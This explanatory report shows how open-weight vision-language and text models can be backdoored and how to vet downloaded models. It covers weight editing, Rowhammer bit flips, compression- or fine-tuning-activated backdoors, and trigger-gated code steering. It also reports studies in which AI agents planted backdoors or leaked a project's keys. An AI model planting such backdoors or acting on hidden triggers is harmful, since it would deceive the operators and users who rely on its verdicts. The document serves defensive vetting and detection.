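Work on this approach has continued. *REDEditing* (2025) aims to reduce the side effects of such edits on ordinary pictures. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ties the backdoor to the meaning of a request instead of a fixed word, so searching through suspicious words would be less useful.

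Another method that borrows from model editing works on more kinds of multimodal model but leaves a more obvious trace. *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests it on CLIP, Stable Diffusion and BLIP, a model that captions pictures. The method needs no training data and reached an ASR of 100% on CLIP, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most two points. It inserts an extra component after the image encoder, which checks each picture for the trigger and, when the trigger is present, replaces the encoder's output with the output for a different picture. The original weights can stay unchanged. A checker can find the addition by comparing the model's structure with the official one, and a component that the standard software does not recognise would normally need its own code to run.

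Guo and colleagues also use the extra component to improve the model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, so that the attacker can advertise the download as better than the original. The photo site should therefore not treat a real improvement in accuracy as a sign of good faith.

### Bits flipped while the model runs

The attacks above alter a model file before the victim downloads it. An attacker can also change the weights of a clean model in memory after the victim has loaded it. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, usually 16 or 32, and flipping one bit can change the weight slightly or by many orders of magnitude.

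The usual method is Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so fast that bits in neighbouring rows flip. According to *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker needs to know the model's weights, have a few ordinary samples and run a program on the same machine as the model. The weights of an open-weight model are already public. Running a program on the same machine is most plausible on rented hardware that several customers share.

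The OneFlip attack flips a single bit in a model's weights. In image classifiers, it had an average attack success rate of 99.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.06%. It was tested on a vision transformer, the type of network that many VLMs use as their encoder, but not on a complete VLM. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit attack on compressed models.

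The best multimodal evidence comes from robot control. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) altered two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. It flipped 68 bits in each model, in OpenVLA-OFT's connector and in the GR00T N1.7 module that links the VLM to the movement generator. In a file the size of the small Qwen model's, 68 bits would be about one in 500 million. The trigger was an ordinary object in the robot's view, and the attacker's only aim was to make the task fail.

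The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT completed its tasks in two of the four sets of simulated tasks.

| Tasks and scene | Original model | After 68 bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, nothing added | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Spatial tasks, a different object added | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Spatial tasks, trigger object added | 97.2% | 9.9% |
| Long tasks, nothing added | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Long tasks, a different object added | 77.0% | 71.0% |
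| Long tasks, trigger object added | 75.5% | 2.0% |

On the long tasks the unaltered model already failed about a quarter of the time when the trigger object was present. To exclude such ordinary failures, Zhao and colleagues use a different definition of ASR from the one in the earlier VLM studies:

ASR = share of successes lost when the trigger is present × (clean success after ÷ clean success before)

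For the spatial tasks, the flips removed 89.9% of the successes, and multiplying that figure by 98.0/97.6 gives 90.2%. The ASR ranged from 90.2% to 100% across both models and all four sets of tasks. Clean success fell by at most 1.5 points.

These results are for complete tasks, during which the camera view changes and the robot can correct itself, so they show that a persistent fault in the weights can defeat that correction. The backdoor was also less precise than the clean scores suggest. When the researchers replaced the trigger with a similarly coloured object of the same kind, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was between 65% and 83%. A tester who tries many everyday objects might therefore notice a problem without finding the exact trigger. Zhao and colleagues report no trials on a physical robot, with real memory faults, or against a defence.

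Real memory is harder to control than these experiments assume. *ROBBIN* (2026) explains that an attempt to flip chosen bits can also flip others nearby, and one unplanned flip in the wrong place can wreck the model. Which bits will flip also varies between memory devices, so a plan that works on one machine may fail on another. In the robot experiments, 68 random flips reduced success to zero in every scene, which any operator would notice.

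The hardware risk is nevertheless real. The GPUHammer project's website reports bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor used to run AI models. One flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is sabotage rather than a backdoor. The known countermeasure is error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs many flipped bits. In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025). The GPUHammer researchers say it can slow a model by up to 10%.

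Error correction reduces the risk but does not remove it. *BitHydra* (2025) cites earlier work that flipped bits despite common correction schemes. *BitShield* instead checks the model while it runs, looking for changes in both the weights and the program's instructions, and is designed for models compiled into stand-alone programs. Inspecting only the downloaded file would miss these bit-flip attacks, because the file never changes. Reloading the model from an intact file normally restores the correct weights.

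### Backdoors that wake after compression or fine-tuning

Users often change a model after downloading it. The photo site might compress the stranger's VLM to fit on a cheaper machine, or fine-tune it on its own labelled uploads. An attacker can prepare the weights so that the backdoor works only after the user makes one of these changes. The attacker has to control the published weights and guess what the user will do, but needs no access afterwards.

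Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer digits. Rounded to one decimal place, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different sets of full-precision weights therefore produce the same compressed model, and an attacker can look for a set that behaves well at full precision but contains a backdoor once rounded. Someone who tests the full-precision download would see nothing wrong, even with the correct trigger. Testers can avoid this by running every test on the compressed version that will be deployed. A large difference between the two versions' answers would be a warning, but it may appear only when the trigger is present.

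Fine-tuning a model can also trigger a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which this happened in language models. That result does not establish that the method works in VLMs, where a user might train the connector, the language model or both.

Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues trained backdoors into speech models and removed them by fine-tuning on clean data. In the text models edited with BadEdit, fine-tuning mostly left the backdoor in place. An attacker can also prepare a model so that fine-tuning activates a backdoor. The photo site should therefore repeat its tests after fine-tuning, even if the downloaded model passed them.

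### What comparison with the original can show

Direct editing involves no poisoned dataset or suspicious training run, so tools that rely on finding one are useless against it. It can also replace hours of training with minutes of computing and a handful of examples.

But an edited file differs from the original, often in only a few places, and a checker who has both can subtract one from the other:

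difference = weights in the stranger's file − weights in the developer's file

If someone claims to have republished a public VLM unchanged, subtracting the original weights from the republished ones should give zero everywhere, and even a single altered bit would show. The checker does not need to know the trigger or what any change does. This comparison takes little effort and puts the defender in a very strong position.

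The photo site's stranger claims to have fine-tuned the model, so some differences from the public model are expected, but their location can still be informative. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout every part the trainer chose to update, while BadEdit and EvilEdit concentrated their changes in a few layers. If the stranger describes a full fine-tuning run but nearly all the weights are identical to the public model's, the description is false. The engineer should compare the files part by part, because a single similarity score for the whole model could hide a change to 2% of it.

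A concentrated difference in the weights is suspicious but does not prove tampering, since honest developers also update selected layers and use editing tools to correct facts. A widely spread difference does not rule out tampering either. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker can fine-tune a handcrafted model before handing it over, which restores lost accuracy and would also hide the original edits among thousands of other changes.

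A LoRA file contains only weight changes, so tests on LoRA files give some idea of how much a checker can learn from weight changes alone. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026; not the Liu and Zhang who developed BadVision) measured how strongly each LoRA file for an image generator changed the model's response to every token in its vocabulary. A backdoored file tended to produce an unusually strong response to its trigger. The method caught 96.55% of 840 backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of 840 harmless ones. All the backdoors were made by training, so these rates may not hold for backdoors made by editing weights. All of them also used text triggers, and the method offers no direct way to find an image trigger in a VLM.

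Comparison also requires a trustworthy original, which does not exist for a third party's new connector or a model that its publisher trained from scratch. In those cases the checker, like the customer Hong and colleagues describe, has only the suspicious weights to examine.

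## Checking a model's origin, files and code

Comparing a downloaded model with the original can expose even a single altered bit, but only if the checker has the genuine original. The first checks therefore establish where the files came from. They need little computing power and no knowledge of a backdoor's trigger.

| Check, in order | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
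| Identify the publisher | Who controls the account | Whether they are honest, and whether someone else has broken in |
| Verify a signature or an independently published hash | The files are the ones that the publisher signed or hashed | Whether those files were harmless |
| Choose a file format that cannot run code | Opening the weights will not start a hidden program | How the weights make the model behave |
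| Compare each component with the official release | Which parts are unchanged | Whether the changes to the other parts are innocent |
| Read any custom code | It contains no obvious malicious instructions | Well-disguised instructions, and anything in the weights |

### Identifying the publisher

A famous name on a model's page is weak evidence of who made it. Hive Security, a security blog, reports that a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and drew 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before its removal. It carried a malicious payload, and nobody knows how many people it harmed. The blog also warns of accounts whose names differ from a trusted one by a letter or two, and of attackers who take over trusted names. Following a link from the developer's website is safer than searching Hugging Face.

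Knowing who published a model does not rule out a break-in at the publisher. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could change a model's weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that trains its own models faces the same risk.

Many people knowingly download altered models from strangers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in *Ghost Hunt*, meaning that their tendency to refuse requests has been removed. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from those of the official models, so comparing them with the originals would not show which ones are backdoored.

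### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the published one, the file is identical to the one the publisher hashed.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of text-only models, Tanveer (2026) points out that a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. Someone who can replace a file on a model's page may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it. A hash on the developer's website, or one that the site recorded when it first approved the model, is better evidence. Even then, a match shows only that the file has not changed since someone hashed it, so a model that already had a backdoor would also match.

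A digital signature also shows who signed a model. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, a free signing service, links a signature to an existing account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, released in 2025, signs a list of hashes covering all of a model's files, so replacing any file invalidates the signature. Tanveer also mentions signed commits, which show who made each change to a repository, and lineage tools, which trace a model back to the one it was derived from. None of these methods tests how the model behaves.

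A provenance record describes how a release was built, from what source and on which system. An attacker who gets into the release process can obtain a valid record for a harmful release. Bansal's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* describes a worm that compromised 73 software packages hosted by Microsoft and got past integrity checks by abusing the legitimate system for issuing these records. The packages were ordinary software, but a model's provenance record could fail in the same way.

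Signing seems to have been optional on public model hubs as of late 2026. Hive Security describes Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models, as an open publishing platform with automated vetting. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that platforms enforce signing, and Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. Both companies have an interest in the problem because they sell security products, but they would have little reason to ask for these measures if the hubs already required them. It is unclear how many published models are signed. A valid signature is useful to someone checking a model, who should treat its absence as normal.

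### File formats and comparison with the official release

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from harmful behaviour that the model has learned. Choosing safetensors over pickle addresses only the malicious code. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous code, but Hive Security reports that attackers have found ways around the scanner. Refusing pickle files is therefore safer than relying on a clean scan.

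The next step is to compare the download with the official release one component at a time. The configuration, tokenizer files and chat template should match unless the publisher has explained a change. If the publisher claims to have trained only the language model, the weights of the vision encoder and connector should also match.

Microsoft's security team recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. According to Pogorelec, the team looks at the size of the changes as well as their location, since the kind of backdoor Microsoft studied tends to make large changes to a few small groups of weights. A checker can therefore look for a few unusually large changes even when fine-tuning has altered weights throughout the model, although a backdoor inserted through ordinary training may not cause any.

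Tampering can alter very few of a model's parameters. Tanveer put a backdoor into Phi-2, a text-only model, by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%). The edit took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next word matched the original's at every position. Such an edit is much harder to find without the original model. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without the original, labelled all 17 clean models in its test "suspicious".

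### Backdoors in the program code

A download can pass a comparison of its weights and still contain a backdoor. Some models come with their own program code, which defines how the layers connect and runs every time the model processes an input. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hid a backdoor in this code. They added a step that looks for a trigger in the text and, on finding it, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state:

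new state = old state + *T* × *s*

*T* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *s* pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen behaviour. The attacker does not need to poison training data or change the original weights.

When *T* is 0, the added step does nothing, so the model gives the same answers as the original. Backdoors put in by training usually cause at least small differences on ordinary inputs, which a careful comparison may detect, but this one causes none. Briglia and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary inputs was unchanged in all their question-answering tests.

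A scan for unusual values in the original weights would miss this backdoor too. But the numbers in *s* are saved with the model, so a complete list of the saved contents should include an entry that the official release lacks. Some common inspection tools would omit this entry because they list only trainable parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning would not remove the trigger detector, because the detector has no trainable parameters.

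The researchers tested six models on nine datasets. The table gives their results when the trigger was present.

| Attacker's goal | Models | Test data | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless questions about pictures | Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | FineVision, TextVQA | ASR of 100% for Qwen3-VL, 98.7% and 99.8% for LLaVA |
| Judge harmful pictures harmless | Same two | VHD11K, HOD | ASR of 100% for both models on both datasets |
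| Name the wrong make of car | Same two | Stanford Cars | "Near-perfect" ASR |
| Add nudity to generated pictures | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX-1 | COCO, VISU, MMA, Ring-a-Bell | Nudity in 19–77%, 47–75% and 75–96% of pictures respectively |
| Add violence to generated pictures | Same three | Same four | Violence in 27–79%, 52–100% and 89–99.6% respectively |
| Favour one gender in image search | BLIP | COCO | Women in 65.1% of top results, up from 15.2%; men in 75.9%, up from 30.8% |

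The attack in the second row is almost exactly what the photo site fears. The researchers tested both models on more than 19,000 harmful pictures, and with the trigger present, the models labeled every one harmless. The backdoor may account for somewhat less than 100% of these errors, since the count includes the models' ordinary mistakes.

The trigger was always in the text, so someone uploading a picture to the photo site could not insert it. If the site's own question happened to contain the trigger, the model would pass every forbidden picture, and the engineer would notice as soon as they tested the model on the old labelled uploads.

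The evidence for image generators comes from another VLM, which judged whether each picture contained nudity or violence. Without the trigger, it found violence in at most 0.4% of pictures, but nudity in up to 22.7% of those from Ring-a-Bell, a set of only 44 prompts. On COCO, with more than 10,000 prompts, the trigger raised the share judged to contain nudity from 0.3% to 19.3% for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.8% to 90.5% for FLUX-1.

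The image-search attack was cruder than the others. The trigger changed who appeared in the results, but it also made the search worse, which users might well notice. The share of searches with a correct picture in first place fell from 34.8% to 11.7% when the attack favoured women, and from 44.8% to 15.6% when it favoured men.

All of these attacks depend on the victim running the publisher's code. Hugging Face's software runs that code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Briglia and colleagues note that legitimate models from Microsoft, Salesforce and others also require the setting, so a request to turn it on is not suspicious in itself. The code can also come in a separate software package, for example one advertised as a faster version of a well-known model. Safetensors does not protect users in either case because the code is not in the weights file.

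### Whether people can find the backdoor by reading

Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners four files of model code to review. Ten were PhD students, one was a master's student and three worked in industry. The files were clean and backdoored versions of the code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file and followed the style of the surrounding code.

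The reviewers first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, with no warning about backdoors. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file. They gave reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features, and none raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would work, and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, but nobody found the one in BLIP, and several pointed to harmless code instead.

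The study is small, and the researchers treat it as qualitative evidence. The reviewers had five minutes, much less than a serious security review would take. But they had only four files to read, while a real engineer would first have to find the right file in a large repository. The results suggest that a quick read by a competent person is worth very little.

Checking the code is easier when an engineer knows which version is official, because standard software can list every line that differs. An ordinary fine-tuned copy of a public model should not need extra lines, since it should run on the original developer's code. If the engineer loads only the weights and uses the official code, the added step never runs and this type of backdoor cannot work. A model with a new design may have no official code, and then someone has to review all of the model's code.

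### An audit that watches the model run

Since reading was so unreliable, Briglia and colleagues proposed an audit that monitors the model's internal activity. A normal model's internal state changes fairly smoothly from one layer to the next, and suddenly adding *s* disturbs that pattern. The audit measures how similar each layer's state is to the previous layer's, establishes the usual range from clean inputs, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside it. The checker does not need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

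In Qwen3-VL, the audit flagged all 500 triggered questions and 2.6% of ordinary ones. In BLIP, it flagged 1,386 of 1,500 triggered searches (92.4%) and 9.9% of ordinary ones. It could also identify the word most responsible for an alert, which was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases for Qwen3-VL and 1,410 of 1,500 for BLIP. Removing that word usually ended the alert. An engineer would therefore have a good chance of identifying the trigger from one alert.

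The audit can detect the backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so a week of monitoring without a detection does not show that a model is free of backdoors. At a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, a site with 100,000 uploads a day would have about 2,600 false alarms to investigate daily. The researchers tested the audit against only two attacks, both their own, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the audit could make the disturbance harder to detect.

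### Public demonstrations in 2026

Several researchers showed in 2026 how cheaply someone could prepare a backdoored model for others to download, though most worked with text-only models. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model that appears to have been text-only. It took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* reports that she needed only ten training examples and that the backdoor could let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Such attacks leave almost no trace, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

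A published training set is hard to check for backdoors because a few altered examples can be enough to create one. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study that backdoored a code-writing model with about 20 altered examples out of 450,000. A person who checked 1,000 of those examples at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing an altered one.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor put into an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks) by editing fewer than ten of the model's internal units, without retraining. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to examine the weights. But Pogorelec reports that Microsoft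 researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals.

Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents act against their users, including by running an attacker's code. In October, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* demonstrated a similar attack with a backdoored seven-billion-parameter model. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model used a coding agent to send out a project's passwords and keys. These attacks worked through text, and they did so much damage because the agents had access to files and commands. A backdoored image filter that can only answer "pass" or "block" could give wrong verdicts but could not steal passwords.

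In October, the company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models. *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (The Datatech Times, 2026) relies on the company's announcement, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test. It also provides no direct evidence about image or sound triggers.

The demonstration closest to the photo site's problem appeared on November 20. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes TrojanMaxxing, by researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The researchers had two commercial AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, put backdoors into five small open-weight VLMs, including the content-moderation models LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2. The trigger was an invisible change to the picture. Each backdoor cost less than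 $30, and the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

Some of these edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, or about 6,000 weights in a model with two billion. Attackers no longer need much money or specialist skill, so the photo site should not assume it is too small to be a target.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using a backdoored multimodal model maliciously. Researchers made all the backdoored models described above, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus by November 2026. But attackers do use model hubs for malicious uploads, such as the fake OpenAI repository. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the effects of a successful backdoor look like occasional mistakes, which few users would investigate.

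### The photo site's two downloads

The public VLM passes the checks easily. The engineer follows the link from the company's website, confirms the hashes against an independent copy and loads the safetensors files with standard software. The company, or someone who broke into its systems, could still have tampered with the model before release, and the site has to accept that risk if it uses the model.

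A fine-tuned version is harder to judge when its publisher is known only by an account name. A matching hash shows only that the download is complete and unaltered. Suppose the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and all the vision encoder's weights match the official release. This rules out attacks that alter the encoder, such as BadVision. The connector and language model differ throughout, as expected after fine-tuning, and the changes don't stand out in any small group of weights. But an attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the language model alone, so a matching encoder doesn't show that the whole model is safe.

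If the stranger has included custom code, the engineer can leave it out and run the weights on the company's code. If a supposed fine-tune does not run on the company's code, it does not match its description, and the site should reject it.

Even after these checks, the site cannot tell whether the changed weights are harmless. It could avoid the problem by fine-tuning the public VLM on its own few thousand labelled uploads, though accuracy might be somewhat lower. If it prefers the stranger's model, the engineer has to test that model's behaviour.

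## Testing a model for a hidden backdoor

The photo site's engineer has to test the stranger's model, because neither signatures nor code review can show whether its changed weights are harmless.

Researchers have developed four main kinds of test. Most of the evidence for them comes from text-only models.

| Test | What the checker needs | What a positive result looks like | Mainly tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
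| Searching for a trigger | The weights, sample inputs and a guess at the attacker's goal | A small change to the input that produces the suspected output | Image classifiers, object detectors, text models |
| Inspecting the weights | The weights and, ideally, the original model | Unusual values in a few places | Text models, image-generator LoRA files, five small VLMs |
| Examining internal activations | The weights, many ordinary inputs and usually a clean related model | Inputs that the model processes in an unusual way | Text models |
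| Drawing out memorised training examples | The model files and time to sample many outputs | Fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor | Text models |

### Searching for a trigger

A trigger search, which researchers call trigger inversion, works backwards from the output. The checker chooses an answer that an attacker might want, then looks for a small change to the input that reliably produces it. The photo site would look for a pattern Δ that makes the model pass forbidden pictures:

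find the smallest Δ such that *F′*(*I* + Δ, *q*) = "pass" for most forbidden pictures *I*

The engineer starts with a blank pattern and adds it to a few hundred forbidden pictures from the old uploads. Because the site has the weights, a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would alter the probability of "pass". The program makes the changes that raise this probability, keeps the pattern as small as it can, and repeats the process many times. If a tiny or faint pattern reverses nearly every verdict, the engineer has a candidate trigger and can test it on pictures that were not used in the search.

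Untampered models have such weaknesses too, as BadVision's control search on unaltered encoders showed, so the engineer should run the same search on the public VLM. A pattern suggests tampering if it works much better on the stranger's model than the best pattern the search finds for the public VLM works on that one.

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. Trigger search also took far more computing than inspecting the weights.

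The TrojAI teams found that models often develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors by accident. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker who notices can exploit this much like a planted trigger. Such a weakness is a real problem, but finding one is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

TrojAI covered image classifiers, object detectors, text models and agents trained by trial and error, but no VLMs. Detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. Reese and colleagues describe the traditional methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

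A VLM is easier to search in that a program can adjust a picture gradually. But its answer is free text, which makes the search harder because the checker has to guess what the attacker wants. For the photo site, the guess is easy because "pass" is the only answer an attacker would want. The search can still fail if it looks for the wrong kind of trigger. For example, a search designed to find small patches may miss a faint change across the whole picture or an everyday object in the scene.

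The result also applies only to the setup the checker tested. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can depend on the tools a model has, its permissions or earlier turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify it for use inside another system. The photo site should run its tests through its own software, using the question it will actually ask the model.

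### Inspecting the weights

A checker can also look for weights that training without a backdoor would be unlikely to produce. This is quick because it doesn't require running the model. In TrojAI, weight inspection worked best on smaller models and when the checker had a set of reference models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically.

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel, a November 2026 study of text-only models, shows how much having an original copy of the model helps. Tanveer tried to plant backdoors in 18 models with between 124 million and 31.3 billion parameters. Under the standard set-up, eight produced the chosen output. Each success is based on a single test answer, so these results are not comparable with an attack success rate.

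The best-hidden backdoor was the edit to about 0.0002% of Phi-2's parameters, which barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same text, changing only the random seed. These two untampered models differed about 3,770 times as much as the original and edited versions of Phi-2. The ratio is only a rough guide because GPT-2 is a much smaller model, but someone comparing answers would have had little chance of noticing the edit.

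A checker who compared weights would have found it immediately, because the largest change to any row in the altered parts was 226 standard deviations above the average. Most of Tanveer's other edits were poorly hidden even in the model's behaviour. Of the six altered models that Tanveer compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary predictions. The edited Phi-4-mini became so bad at predicting ordinary text that almost any benchmark would have exposed it.

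The comparison is much less useful when the publisher says they fine-tuned the model. Tanveer tested three altered versions of one Llama model: one with a backdoor added by editing, one with a backdoor added by fine-tuning, and one with only harmless fine-tuning. The weight comparison flagged all three. The largest anomaly was 14.6 standard deviations in the model with the fine-tuned backdoor and 14.1 in the harmless one. The photo site's comparison would therefore probably flag the stranger's model whether or not it contained a backdoor.

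### An AI agent as auditor

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the November study in which commercial AI agents put backdoors into five small VLMs, tested whether an AI agent could find tampering without the original model. The backdoor attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in three content-moderation models and 78% to 100% of the time in two models that answered questions about text in pictures. Scores on ordinary pictures changed by at most two percentage points.

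The researchers gave an agent read-only access to each model's weights for the audit. The agent could not run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered pictures. It had to decide whether the model was edited, unedited or impossible to judge. It flagged every edited model and judged every clean one unedited.

The agent's notes describe three traces:

- A few layers contained unusually large or oddly structured weights, while the neighbouring layers looked normal.
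- Weights in the vision encoder and connector sent a signal through channels that were otherwise inactive.
- Weights in the language model favoured one particular answer, such as "Safe", and suppressed its opposite.

The last of these is especially useful for checking a moderation model, because it shows what the attacker wanted. Clean models sometimes had large weights too, but the agent could attribute them to normal features of the design.

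This is the most encouraging result so far for someone checking a VLM, but it comes from very few models. The researchers made seven altered models and do not say how many clean ones the agent examined. Detecting all seven is compatible with an actual detection rate as low as 65%. If the clean models were the five originals, the lack of false alarms would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

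Dabholkar and colleagues did not test the audit on edits designed to evade it. They asked the editing agents to preserve ordinary performance and make the trigger work, but did not ask them to make the weights look normal. An attacker who expects an audit would have reason to do that too, and the study does not show how well the auditor would detect such edits.

The audit also covered only backdoors made by direct editing. A backdoor added by fine-tuning spreads its changes over many weights and may leave none of the three traces. If the agent judged the stranger's model unedited, the photo site could worry less about a crude edit but would learn little about the stranger's training data.

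### What compression did to the altered models

People sometimes compress a model to try to destroy a backdoor, since rounding the weights can disturb a delicate edit. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six of their altered VLMs to 8 bits and to 4 bits per weight and tested each on 50 sample inputs. They conclude that compression is not a reliable defence, because it either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model.

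The backdoor in one version of ShieldGemma 2 still worked every time at both levels, and the model's ordinary answers barely changed. In PaliGemma, a model that reads text in pictures, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. Several other models lost the backdoor but also became unusable. One compressed moderation model labeled every picture safe, and another produced garbled output.

One result does not fit the researchers' summary. When the altered QwenGuard was compressed to 4 bits, the backdoor never worked, and 98% of ordinary answers matched those of the unedited model at the same compression. At 8 bits, the same altered model failed on almost everything. Compression therefore sometimes removes a backdoor with little effect on ordinary answers, but a user cannot predict when it will.

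The failures could serve as a warning sign. The unedited models worked at both compression levels, so the edits caused the breakdowns. If the stranger's model stops working at a compression level where the public VLM still works, the engineer has good reason to look more closely. But the ShieldGemma 2 result shows that a model can pass this test with its backdoor intact.

In Tanveer's text-only models, simulated compression was more effective. Three altered models reliably produced the attacker's exact output before compression, and none did so afterwards. Tanveer did not measure whether the compressed models remained useful, and warns that an attacker could prepare for compression.

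### Scanning LoRA files

LoRA files are easier to inspect than complete models because they contain only weight changes. TokenScanner, by Liu and Zhang, looks for tokens (words or pieces of words) that a LoRA file makes an image generator respond to unusually strongly. The trigger and similar words tend to stand out because training a backdoor usually repeats the trigger many times.

The scanner then measures how far these responses stand out and compares the result with scores from 200 harmless LoRA files. It flags a file that scores at or above the harmless files' 90th percentile. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding loading time, and generates no pictures.

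TokenScanner's overall detection rate was 96.55%. It caught every backdoored file in five of the seven attack settings, but only 80% in the hardest. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate from 10.95% to 5.24%, but also lowered the detection rate to 84.29%.

When TokenScanner flags a file, it also gives a ranked list of suspected trigger tokens. The true trigger, or part of it, ranked first in 89.4% of the backdoored files and in the top five in 99.4%. A checker can therefore enter the top five tokens as prompts and look at the resulting images, which makes the high false-alarm rate much less of a problem.

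Liu and Zhang did not test the scanner against attackers who know how it works. In one test on a different image generator, the response to the trigger spread over more than 900 similar tokens, and the scanner detected backdoors less well until the researchers changed a setting.

### Examining internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning an input into an answer. A backdoored model must process a triggered input differently at some point, so a checker can look for inputs that produce unusual activations.

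Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a way to do this without knowing the trigger. The checker takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The checker then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and gives each prompt *x* a score:

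score(*x*) = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations on *x*

A high score means the suspect is doing something its imitator did not learn. In one test, the suspect was a text model that answered with a quotation from Lord Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The highest-scoring group consisted of ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which did not set off the backdoor. A checker could therefore have learned the trigger's general subject without using the trigger.

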